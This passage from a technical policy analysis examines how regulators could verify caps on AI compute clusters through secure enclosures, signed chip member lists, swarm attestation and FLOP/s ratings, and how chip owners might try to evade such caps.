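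None of these attacks extracted a signing key from an Nvidia GPU. The same methods might not work on an AI chip, which is built differently from a CPU. But the lack of a published attack is only weak evidence of security when a system is hard for outsiders to study. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. And if a pod's member list includes CPUs, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a stolen CPU key could be enough to let an impostor in.

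### Proving where a chip is

Since the attacks, some blockchain projects have started to check where a processor is as well as what it runs. According to Chuang and colleagues, users can either require proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre or accept only particular CPUs they know are in safe places.

An ordinary attestation may not show where a processor is or who controls it. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to a forum post, anyone could run it on a suitable Intel server in a basement. The resulting attestation would look exactly like one from Google's data centre. Intel has published a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not available when the post appeared. Another remedy, Proof of Cloud, links attestations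 to a known data centre, but its users still have to trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware (Rezabek, 2026).

The cloud provider is the wrong party to trust for a limit on cluster size, because it may be the one exceeding the limit. An endorsement from someone else would be more useful. For example, inspectors who had counted the chips in a hall could sign a list of the chips' public keys, and a regulator could accept attestations only from chips on the list. The list would become unreliable as soon as the owner could open a server unobserved, so the inspectors would need cameras, or casings that protect the chips between visits.

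### Secure enclosures

A secure enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. Its seal might contain flecks in a random pattern, which inspectors photograph at installation and compare with the seal on their next visit. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately when someone tries to open it. For example, it might have a mesh of fine wires around the electronics, and cutting the mesh would trigger a circuit that erases the chip's keys or permanently disables the chip. Banks already use devices like this to protect the keys for card payments.

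Tamper-evident seals do not stop an attack, so they deter only an owner who fears discovery. If extracting a key takes less than an hour, as it did with the Intel servers, the owner could have the key months before an inspector notices the broken seal.

Petrie and Aarne call such an owner a covert adversary, and one who cheats openly an overt adversary. They consider tamper evidence enough for verifying whether an owner has kept to the rules. To guarantee how a chip will behave in future, they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get round the rules. A limit that is supposed to survive resale is a guarantee of this kind.

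Even against covert owners, seals reveal widespread tampering more reliably than the theft of a single key. If an owner opened 100 of 10,000 enclosures, inspectors who examined 300 at random would probably notice, but they would have only a 26% chance of noticing if the owner opened ten. The owner could also hide those ten chips by claiming that they had failed and gone to a scrapyard. If 2% of the chips fail each year, there would be 200 genuine failures as well. Inspectors would therefore need to see every enclosure, including those of failed chips, and cancel the keys of any chip that leaves service.

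Tamper-responsive enclosures are harder to build. They have to work when the owner has cut the power, so they probably need a battery. They also have to let out the heat of a chip that uses hundreds of watts, and technicians can't open them for ordinary repairs. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 200 each year, the owner would lose about 2% of the chips over four years. That loss alone would use up the 1–2% increase in cost that Petrie and Aarne think buyers would typically tolerate.

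The response to tampering also has to stop the chip from computing. If it only erased the key, the chip could no longer join an attested cluster, but an owner with thousands of opened chips could still connect them into a cluster without attestation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. That standard suits a treaty with regular inspections much better than exported chips that inspectors may never see again.

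Ansari also warns that a guarantee processor in one enclosure is a single point of failure. An alternative design by Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would check a licence independently and control some of the logic that the chip needs to work. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but the blocks would lack a protective boundary of their own. Ansari classes the design as plausible but without a working prototype.

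### Who else has to be trusted

An enclosure protects the chip from its owner, but the owner and other states also have to trust the organisations that make and manage the chips.

| Party | What it controls | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The chip's design, device key and certificate | It could build in a hidden exception, keep copies of the keys or certify an ordinary computer as an AI chip |
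| Key registry | The list of genuine and cancelled keys | It could add a false entry or leave a stolen key on the list |
| Firmware signer | Which firmware the chips accept | It could approve a version that ignores the limit |
| Whoever may change the cap | The permitted cluster size | It could raise the limit for an ally or lower it for a competitor |

Nvidia installs the device keys in its current products, signs their firmware and runs a service that checks their attestations. Customers can also run the check themselves or use an Intel service that supports H100s and B200s. But an independent service can only confirm that a chip matches what Nvidia has certified, not that Nvidia certified it honestly.

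Most companies that rent GPUs can probably accept this, but a rival of the United States has more reason to worry. The forum post suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep their processors' root keys, and that a secret government order could force them to disclose these keys. The author admits this is speculative. A chipmaker could reduce the risk by having each chip generate its own key, so that no copy exists elsewhere, but outsiders would need a way to verify that the chip works like this.

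A key registry can cancel a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. An owner who has extracted a key will not report it. The server that Chuang and colleagues attacked had Intel's highest rating at the time. The cancellation also has to reach the chips that rely on the registry. A pod that works offline with a permanent member list would keep accepting a cancelled key.

The firmware signer's mistakes can remain dangerous for years, because signatures on old versions stay valid and an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses older firmware. Some devices already have this feature. Rollback protection helps only if the chip receives the newer version, so their proposal also includes licences that expire.

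### Requiring several signatures

Requiring signatures from several parties, such as the five out of seven that Petrie and Aarne suggest, makes it much harder to forge a change to the cap or the firmware. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. Requiring five signatures out of seven instead of relying on a single signer lowers the chance that a thief gets enough keys that year from 5% to about 1 in 170,000, provided that the thefts are independent. They would not be independent if all seven signers used the same flawed equipment.

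For rival states, who the signers are matters just as much. Suppose the United States and its allies choose three of the seven signers, China and its partners choose three, and the last is neutral. If any change takes five signatures, neither side can raise the limit without at least one signature from the other, even if the neutral signer agrees. But either side can also block changes, including lowering the limit or repairing a security flaw, by withholding its three signatures.

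Expiring licences make such a veto more powerful. If renewals also took five signatures, either side could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If they took only three, each side could keep its own chips running under the old limit after the others had agreed to lower it. If they took four, neither side could renew licences alone or block renewals without the neutral signer, who would then have a great deal of power.

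Petrie and Aarne would let different types of update require approval from different parties, so licences and the cap could have different rules. They also mention that an update could change the rules for approving later updates. This would let the parties replace a signer, but also let five of the seven signers remove the other two. Changing the approval rules should therefore probably require all seven signatures.

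The signers also need to be able to examine what they approve. According to the forum post, outsiders can inspect Google's published firmware but not rebuild it, because Google has not released the source code. If seven parties signed a file like that, they would mostly be trusting whoever wrote it. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee system to be open source so that other parties can audit it. Each signer could then rebuild the firmware and check that it was identical to the file they were asked to sign.

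The parties could also share control of device certificates. Representatives of several states could watch the factory install the keys, and other chips could accept a certificate only if enough of those representatives had signed it. A dishonest employee acting alone could not then certify an ordinary computer as an AI chip. But these signatures would not stop an owner from extracting a genuine chip's key after delivery.

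## Whether the member list can be complete

Signed statements can't prove that a member list is complete, even if every device key is safe and each statement really comes from the chip it names. A regulator who collects statements from 256 chips can be sure that all 256 belong to the cluster, but can't rule out a 257th. An operator could connect another chip without having it sign anything, and the regulator would receive the same 256 statements.

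*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the guarantee-processor proposal, describes two uses for such checks. A data-centre operator may want to prove that all the chips it bought are connected in one place, so nobody has diverted any. Signatures help a lot here, because the operator wants every chip to respond. A user may also want to prove that its chips form only small clusters, to avoid closer scrutiny. This is much harder, because the user gains by leaving chips out. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if regulators don't know which devices a training cluster includes, a developer can report on only some of them.

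Assurance that the list is complete has to come from how the listed chips behave. If they all refuse to exchange data at high speed with any unlisted device, keeping a 257th chip off the list also keeps it out of the cluster's high-speed network.

### Why a limit on each chip's links fails

A limit of two fast links per chip permits a ring of any length, whether six chips or 6,000. Every chip in either ring has two genuine neighbours, so a chip's own links don't show which ring it is in. The total numbers of chips and links don't show the ring size either, because a thousand rings of six contain 6,000 chips and 6,000 links, the same as one ring of 6,000.

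The long ring would be useful for training. In the standard method for averaging updates around a ring, each chip sends 1.67 times the size of the updates if there are six chips, and almost exactly twice their size if there are 6,000. The main drawback is that the number of steps rises from 10 to 11,998, and each step adds a small delay. If the rule allowed three links per chip, the owner could avoid most of that delay by arranging the 6,000 chips as a branching tree, with every chip within 11 links of the centre.

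A limit of one link per chip would work, but it would allow only pairs. Any higher limit permits a cluster of any size.

### One list for the whole cluster

The remedy is a single member list that all the chips share. A regulator, or another body whose signature the chips accept, signs a file with four kinds of entry:

- the public key and peak rate of every member
- the total of those rates
- an issue number, higher than that of any earlier list
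- an expiry time

A chip accepts the list if the signature is valid, its own key is on the list, the rates add up to the stated total and the total is within the limit. The list must also be unexpired, and its issue number must be no lower than the last one the chip accepted. The chip then exchanges data at full speed only with chips that hold a key on the list and have accepted the same issue.

As in a pod, these checks between neighbours limit the whole cluster. Every chip that a member has a fast exchange with is on the member's list and has accepted the same issue. The same is true of those chips' neighbours, and so on through the cluster. A search from any member therefore never reaches a chip that isn't on the list, so the cluster's capacity can't exceed the signed total. With a limit of six chips, a ring of 6,000 is impossible because the seventh chip has no key on the list.

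Most of the parts, such as identity checks, a limit on the total and an approval that can expire, come from the published proposals for an adjustable cap. However, Petrie and Aarne's seven steps for forming a cluster include neither a signed total nor an issue number. The single expiring list is a synthesis of these proposals, and apparently nobody has published it as a complete design, let alone built or attacked it.

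The argument also assumes that every member obeys the rule, that no chip belongs to two lists at once, and that data can't leave quickly by some other route. An owner who wants a larger cluster will try to violate whichever assumption is weakest.

### Counting the devices in a swarm

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in swarms, large networks of simple devices such as sensors or robots, in which each device communicates only with its direct neighbours. Collective attestation checks all the devices in a swarm together. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, presented what they believed was the first scheme for large swarms. It works as follows:

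1. A trusted operator gives each device a key, along with certificates for its identity and software. Neighbouring devices check these certificates and agree on a shared key.
2. A verifier sends a random challenge to any one device, which sends a request to its neighbours, and they pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent. It enters the count only once, even if other neighbours contact it later.
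3. Each parent checks the software of its children and adds up the numbers they report. It then sends its own parent two totals: how many devices took part and how many passed.
4. The first device signs the final totals, which do not include itself. In a swarm of eight, the verifier accepts only if both totals are seven.

Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of up to a million devices. When the devices formed a tree, the running time grew only with the logarithm of their number, so it should be practical to count the devices in even the largest AI clusters this way.

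But the verifier has to know in advance that the swarm has eight devices. It notices a missing device because the count falls short, and it would also notice a ninth that had properly joined. A ninth device that no honest member has accepted as a neighbour doesn't affect the count, even if it is wired to a compromised member.

SEDA also assumes that the operator is honest and that attackers can change only a device's software. But the owner of an AI cluster is both the operator and the possible attacker, and can take the chips apart. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who extracts all the keys from one device can copy it, and can forge its result and those of all the devices below it in the tree. An owner who did this to a single chip near the top could therefore forge the results of thousands of others.

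One suggested defence is to have each device's grandparent check it as well as its parent, which works as long as no two neighbouring devices are physically compromised. Another applies if attackers must take a device offline for some minimum time to extract its keys. The other devices can then check at shorter intervals that every device on a master list still responds, and stop trusting any that doesn't. DARPA, a later scheme described in *slimIoT* (2018), uses this method and requires knowing the minimum time an attack takes.

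That bound would be short for AI chips if they were as easy to attack as the Intel servers from which researchers extracted a key in about 15 minutes. Chips in a rack could easily check one another every minute. But operators often take chips offline for repairs, and somebody would have to inspect each one before it could return. An owner could also switch off the whole cluster, and then no chip would be running to detect that the others were missing.

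Later schemes improved other parts of SEDA. *SANA*, by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2016), lets anyone verify the combined report, which would be useful if several states wanted to check the same cluster. These schemes have trouble with moving devices because, as *ERASMUS* (2017) notes, the arrangement of the swarm has to stay almost static during a check. Chips bolted into racks meet this condition much better than robots do.

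*ERASMUS* also describes how much a verifier can learn from a check, which ranges from a single yes or no for the whole swarm to the state of each device and a map of the connections. To enforce a limit on cluster size, a verifier needs at least the identities of the members, because a total alone doesn't show whether a chip also belongs to another cluster.

Checking a sample of the chips can't replace checking all of them, because one compromised chip can be enough to join two clusters. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, a verifier needs to check only about 9% of them for 95% confidence in the result, with a 1% margin of error. In a swarm of 100,000, that margin is 1,000 devices.

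### Who decides which chips are members

Chips cannot safely vouch for one another in place of a central signer, because one machine can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that if a network admits any newcomer that a certain number of members vouch for, attackers who control that many identities can admit as many fake members as they like.

Testing members' computing power doesn't stop one attacker from posing as several members. A network could require each member to solve a puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members. Unless all members take the test at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same hardware to pass as any number. Douceur concluded that large networks need an authority to certify identities, though it may be implicit, such as the company that builds keys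 into the hardware.

An owner trying to stay under a size limit gains little from fake members, because each one adds to the cluster's total. The owner gains more by putting many chips behind one identity, for example by copying a stolen key to a hundred chips that then count as one. Fake members would be useful to an owner who had secretly sold some chips and wanted other chips to answer in their place. The authority therefore needs to ensure both that each chip has only one key and that each key belongs to only one chip.

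Douceur does not explain how to ensure that each machine gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, in practice this requires a manual or in-person process, and the authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. For AI chips, this would mean witnesses at the factory and inspections after the sale.

The members also need to hold the same list. Without a central signer, a compromised chip could send different versions to different members. Byzantine agreement protocols let the honest members settle on a single version, and the usual ones work as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty. A cluster of 600 chips could therefore tolerate up to 199 compromised ones. But this limit applies to identities rather than machines, and Douceur points out that the protocol tolerates fewer faulty machines if each has several identities.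 If each has four, the protocol can tolerate only a twelfth of the machines being faulty.

If an authority signs the list, the chips only need to compare issue numbers, which is much simpler. Agreement would still be useful among the signers if several states shared the task. In either case, agreement ensures only that the honest parties have the same list, which may still omit a connected chip.

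### Keys that change with the membership

A standard for encrypted group chats already provides the kind of continuous group key agreement that *Memo* suggested for guarantee processors. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's history into epochs. Each epoch has a fixed set of authenticated members and a secret that only they know. To add or remove someone, a member sends a message that starts a new epoch with a fresh secret.

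MLS arranges its keys in a tree, so the work of an update grows with the logarithm of the group's size. In a group of 600 chips, that is about ten steps for each chip that updates its keys. Petrie and Aarne propose a single sending key per chip, which makes it harder to recover from a theft than with a tree. Barnes and colleagues explain that to shut out someone who has stolen its keys, a group that uses sending keys needs a number of update messages that grows with the square of its size. For 600 chips, that is roughly 360,000 messages.

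An MLS epoch is much like a version of the member list, and the two could change together. MLS lets any member of a chat group add a newcomer, so the chips would need an additional rule to reject any addition that isn't on a newly signed list. The table compares how SEDA, MLS and a signed member list handle changes.

| | A device joins | A device fails | A device leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | It exchanges certificates and agrees on a key with each neighbour | The count falls short, so the verifier rejects the whole swarm | The verifier needs to know the new size |
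| MLS | A member adds it and starts a new epoch | The group carries on until a member removes it | A member removes it and starts a new epoch, whose secret it does not receive |
| Signed member list | The authority signs a new issue with its key and a new total | The other chips carry on, and the signed total is now too high | The authority signs a new issue without its key |

A capacity limit still holds when a chip fails, because the signed total is still an upper bound, so the operator can wait for a convenient time to apply for a replacement. When the new issue arrives, all the members have to switch to it together, since a chip with the new issue won't communicate with a chip that still has the old one. The operator would probably pause the training run for the switch, as it often has to do anyway when a chip fails.

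### Two lists that share a chip

Suppose the limit is 600 chips and an owner registers two clusters of 500. Both lists pass, but one chip, X, is on both. X exchanges data with the other 499 chips on each list, so 999 chips are connected.

If chips may hold two lists at once, the owner does not have to compromise X, because X's ordinary software can pass data from one half to the other. If each chip may hold only one list, the owner has to compromise X so that it gives one issue number to the first half and a different one to the second. The other 998 chips follow the rules and cannot detect the mismatch.

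X now passes averaged updates between chips that are supposed to be in separate clusters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this may be far cheaper than compromising every chip. Through an H100's network port, X could exchange the 140 gigabytes of updates from the earlier example in about three seconds, instead of 140 seconds at 1 GB/s. If X were on twenty lists of 500, it would connect 9,981 chips, including itself.

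The defence is to allow each chip on only one unexpired list at a time. The authority keeps a register of all unexpired lists and refuses to sign a new one that contains a key from any of them. This works even if the owner has compromised X, because the honest chips in the second cluster never receive a valid list with X's key on it.

The rule requires central approval of the lists, because chips that check a local table of public keys, as in one of Petrie and Aarne's versions, have no information about lists elsewhere. If several authorities sign lists, they have to share one register, or each could list X once. An American and a Chinese authority would then have to exchange the identifiers of every listed chip, although they could probably compare coded versions that don't reveal the owners.

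Moving a chip between clusters also takes time. When X leaves the first cluster, that cluster's old list may still be valid, and any chip that hasn't received the new list will continue to accept X. The authority can wait for the old list to expire or collect signed confirmations from the remaining 499 chips. A shorter expiry time reduces the wait, but a cluster has to stop if it can't reach the authority before its list expires. If lists last a day, an operator could reuse a chip the next morning and still keep a cluster running through an outage of a few hours by renewing its list early.

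An owner who can compromise two chips can defeat the rule. If X is on the first list and another compromised chip, Y, is on the second, the owner can run a cable between them and connect 1,000 chips. Both lists are still valid, and no key appears twice. With one live list per chip, joining twenty clusters requires twenty compromised chips instead of one. That helps a lot if each attack takes months in a laboratory, but very little if it takes 15 minutes.

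Inspectors could look for the cable between X and Y, or for the traffic it carries. Baker and colleagues suggest recording random samples of the data that passes between parts of a cluster and comparing them with what the declared work should produce. A chip that regularly sends out 140 gigabytes during work that shouldn't need it would be suspicious. But the recording instruments have to be on the right links, and the owner will try to hide the cable where there are no instruments.

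### Chips without keys

Older AI chips, consumer graphics cards and chips from foreign manufacturers may have no key that the list's signers recognise. Even an H100, which has a device key, doesn't enforce a member list. Protected chips would refuse fast links to all of these, but unprotected chips don't check what they connect to, so an owner can build a large cluster entirely from them without any list.

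An owner could also connect thousands of old chips to a protected cluster through an ordinary computer that uses a stolen key to pose as a member. Limiting each chip to one live list does not prevent this, because the stolen key appears on only one list and the old chips don't need to be on a list.

Consumer hardware is a realistic source of extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, breaching Nvidia's terms of service. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs out of their analysis and call for further research on whether these could be used to violate a treaty. If they could, the authority would have to deal with a vast number of devices in homes and offices.

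Inspectors could bring some older chips into the scheme by counting them and sealing them in a cage whose only data connection to the outside is a network card with its own device key. The list would record the card as one member, with the combined peak rate of all the chips in the cage. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question how to identify different kinds of device securely and combine their separate checks into one system.

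Foreign chips with their own keys would be technically easier to add. A Huawei chip could join a list if the signers accepted Huawei's certificates, but the signers would then have to trust Huawei not to certify two chips with the same key or understate a chip's speed.

### Data that passes through the host

An owner can also get around the member list by sending data through servers' CPUs, or host processors. If the list covers only links between AI chips, the owner can send data from a listed chip through two hosts to a chip on a different list, without compromising any AI chip. An H100's connection to its host is even faster than its network port.

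Adding delay to the host connection, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, probably wouldn't do much to stop the exchange of updates, because the updates are sent in large blocks. Sending 140 gigabytes at 64 gigabytes per second each way takes about two seconds, so an extra millisecond at the start would hardly matter.

A limit on the amount of data would be more effective, and training on text needs so little data that the limit could be low. In the earlier example, a pod of 256 H100s processed four million tokens in about 13 seconds. At four bytes per token, its hosts would need to supply only about 1.2 megabytes per second, less than a hundredth of what one chip could receive under a 1 GB/s limit. Training on video would need more data, and backups would need the same exception as in the FlexHEG rule.

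The alternative is to list the hosts as members with no AI computing capacity and have them exchange data at high speed only with other members. The regulator would then have to trust attestations from CPUs, and researchers have already extracted keys from CPUs. A limit on the host connection is safer because the AI chip can enforce it without relying on the host.

### Sites that nobody has declared

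Even a perfect list for every declared cluster omits any building the owner didn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well a treaty body could find such sites, citing figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres through permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large facilities with good public evidence, so a treaty body with more resources and legal powers should do better.

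Owners are easier to trace than buildings. Epoch linked 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but this bound is ten times the size of the largest cluster Aguirre's proposal would allow.

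Satellites can find large sites without the cooperation of the state concerned. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the centres' cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like other buildings.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
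| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used an automated classifier. The classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

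Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. To find a site of 100 H100s, inspectors would have to pick out one customer among millions of mid-size businesses.

This problem is more serious when the capacity limit is lower. Satellites should find any cluster above Aguirre's upper limit of about 101,000 H100s, unless its owner has hidden it well. Miotti and colleagues' limit of about 10,100 is close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the limit at 16 H100s, which draw about 16 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary office building.

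Some rules need more complete monitoring than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a rule on such work can be verified with high confidence only if monitoring covers virtually all the relevant clusters. A ban on very large training runs can work even if monitoring misses a few small sites, as long as their owners can't combine them.

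Tracking chips may work better than searching for buildings. New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. If a treaty body followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, it would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement.

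For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples from manufacture to destruction. As with servers in a hall, a sample of 300 would probably be enough to reveal the diversion if owners had diverted 1% of the 20.2 million chips. To have a 95% chance of discovering that 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 6,000, or about 3.4 million if only sixteen were missing.

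## Whether total FLOP/s can be bounded from above

Once a regulator has a member list, the cluster's capacity is the sum of the certified peak rates on it. If a cluster contains n₁ chips with rate r₁, n₂ chips with rate r₂ and so on, the rule for a limit L is:

n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … ≤ L

The sum leaves out any chip missing from the list, and its accuracy depends on the rate assumed for each chip. If a rate is too high, the owner has to build a smaller cluster than the rule intends and will probably complain. But the owner has good reason not to report a rate that is too low, since it allows the cluster to exceed the limit. The regulator therefore needs to know the maximum FLOP/s each chip could reach.

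### Why a speed test proves the wrong thing

Timing a chip puts a lower bound on its FLOP/s but not an upper bound. An inspector can give the chip a large matrix multiplication, check the answer and divide the number of operations by the time taken. If an H100 performs 7 × 10¹⁴ operations in a second, it can do at least 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It might be able to do more, because the owner may have lowered the clock speed, left some of the circuits idle or supplied slow software. Checking that the chip is genuine and its answer is correct wouldn't reveal this, and neither would repeating the test.

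Speed tests work well when the chip's owner wants it to look fast, as when a cloud company proves to a customer that it has supplied real H100s. Under a capacity limit, the owner wants the chip to look slow. A test can still expose a false rating if the chip runs faster than its certificate allows, but an owner who controls the chip can easily slow it down during the test.

A test is more informative if somebody else controls the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case review for some exports to China, requires an independent American laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must confirm that the chips' performance is "at or below" the figures in the licence application. It may test a sample of its own choosing, and it can't have a financial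 stake in the sale beyond its fee. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues point out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that testing may be expensive for chips made abroad, because they would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entering the United States.

The laboratory can run the chips at their highest clock speed with the best software it can find, but the rule does not prescribe a method. Timing alone cannot reveal a faster mode that needs a secret command, so the laboratory also needs to know what circuits the chip contains to confirm "at or below".

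### The manufacturer's rating

A chip's peak rate is the number of processing blocks, times the operations each block can perform per clock cycle, times the clock speed. An H100 has 132 active blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle. At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, that makes 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Software cannot exceed this rate on the same circuits at the same clock speed, so the figure is an upper bound as long as its three inputs are right. The manufacturer can put the figure in the certificate for the chip's device key, so that every attestation comes with a rating.

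The clock speed is the least certain of the three. An H100's clock can go up to 1.98 billion cycles per second, which would raise the peak to 1.07 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8% above the rating. The chip's power limit normally keeps it from sustaining that speed during heavy matrix work, but an owner might find a way to raise the limit and improve the cooling. A safe rating should therefore use the highest clock speed the chip can reach under any conditions, which may be higher than the advertised speed.

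Manufacturers already calculate ratings for export control. AMD (2026) publishes them for its server CPUs, using a different government formula from the one for AI chips. It notes that the calculations may change without notice, but a rating in a signed certificate would have to be more stable.

The regulator also has to trust the manufacturer not to understate the rating, even though a low rating may let the manufacturer sell the chip in more countries. US export rules deal with a similar problem by reversing the burden of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips, and it treats certain advanced chips as controlled data-centre chips unless somebody overcomes that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim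 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026 leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

A capacity limit could use the same principle by counting a chip without a reliable rating at the highest rate that a chip of its size could plausibly reach, until the owner or the manufacturer showed that its rate was lower. The factory could help establish the true figure, because it has the chip's layout and can count the processing blocks without relying on the designer. None of this would help if an attacker could forge the certificate.

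### Locked clocks and disabled circuits

A manufacturer can also make a chip slower by capping its clock speed or switching off some of its circuits. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia switches off twelve, partly so it can sell chips that have a few defective blocks. If an owner could switch on all 144, the peak rate would rise by 9%, or by 18% with the faster clock as well. Many of the disabled blocks don't work, so few chips would gain that much.

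How far a regulator can rely on such a lock depends on how the manufacturer made it. The strongest kind uses fuses, tiny connections inside the chip that the factory permanently breaks. A lock in firmware or driver software is much weaker. In 2010, buyers of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found they could switch on its disabled circuits by installing the firmware of a more expensive model. In 2021, Nvidia limited the speed at which its RTX 3060 could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver without the limit. Even with fuses, the regulator has to trust that the manufacturer broke the right ones.

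An owner might also be able to speed up the clock from outside the chip. Chips typically generate their clock by multiplying a slower signal from a crystal on the circuit board. A 10% faster crystal would shorten every cycle, but the chip would still report its normal clock speed if it measured that speed against the same crystal. Some of the chip's links might stop working, which would give a little accidental protection. A better defence would be to put the crystal inside the chip's secure enclosure, or to time the chip against the inspectors' own clock at unexpected moments.

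### Performance counters

H100s already have counters that record floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic on their links. These counters measure how much a chip was used. If an H100 works at 40% of its peak for an hour, even a perfectly accurate counter shows only 40% of its capacity, and if the chip is idle, the counter shows almost nothing. Like a speed test, a counter reading therefore gives only a lower bound on capacity.

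Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest option for metering but the weakest against an adversary, because they are accessible through firmware and the manufacturer designed them for debugging. A regulator who relies on them has to trust the firmware and everyone who can change it.

A counter is more useful if the chip cannot work without it. In Petrie's design with thousands of small security blocks, each block holds a usage allowance that goes down with every authorised computation. A designer could adapt this to cap the chip's computing rate by refilling the allowance at a fixed rate. For example, a chip that received an allowance of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations every second, and could not save unused operations, would average at most 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, whatever its clock speed. The counter would have to cover every circuit and number format, or the owner could exceed the cap by using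 the ones it missed.

On-chip metering would be the most direct way to enforce a rate limit, and the regulator could adjust the limit after the chips are sold. But according to Ansari, it still requires research and development, and there are no working prototypes. Once developed, the new chips would need an estimated four more years to become sufficiently widespread.

### Power draw

Electricity use gives a bound that doesn't depend on the chips' own reports, although inspectors have to trust their meters and know about every supply to the building. Again, the reading shows only what the chips are doing at the time. Ansari mentions that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. At about one kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the building's equipment, 150 busy H100s would use that much, but so would a larger number that were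 idle for part of the day.

The maximum power a building can draw is more useful to a regulator than the power it is drawing. If the supply can deliver at most a megawatt, the chips' total speed is at most a megawatt times the operations per joule of the most efficient chip available. The problem is that efficiency varies between models. An H100 can use 700 watts and an A100 400 watts, but the H100 performs about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per joule. Inspectors who assumed that a hall of H100s contained A100s could therefore underestimate its speed by almost half.

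Chips also become more efficient at lower clock speeds because they need less voltage. Suppose a chip uses half the power at 70% of its full speed. Two thousand chips at that speed would then perform 1.4 times as many operations per second as a thousand at full speed, using the same power. Their combined peak rate would be twice that of the thousand, and the owner could reach it by connecting a larger power supply.

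Ansari warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting training this way. The first problem matters less for a capacity limit, which counts chips regardless of use. But a regulator would still need to know the measurement's margin of error. Until somebody establishes it, power readings are best used to catch large discrepancies. The January 2026 export rule could help because it requires exporters to state a chip's power consumption at its maximum performance, which inspectors could compare with their meter readings.

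### Number formats and sparsity

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, so even an honest manufacturer must specify the format when stating the rate. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. This is why the H100's peak rate is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

Sparsity, a pattern of zeros in the data, can double the rate again. If two numbers in every group of four are zero, the H100 can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Manufacturers count the skipped operations in the advertised rate. Without this pattern, the chip runs at its ordinary rate, called the dense rate.

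The table shows how many H100s a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would allow under each way of counting.

| Format | Peak rate of one H100 | H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|
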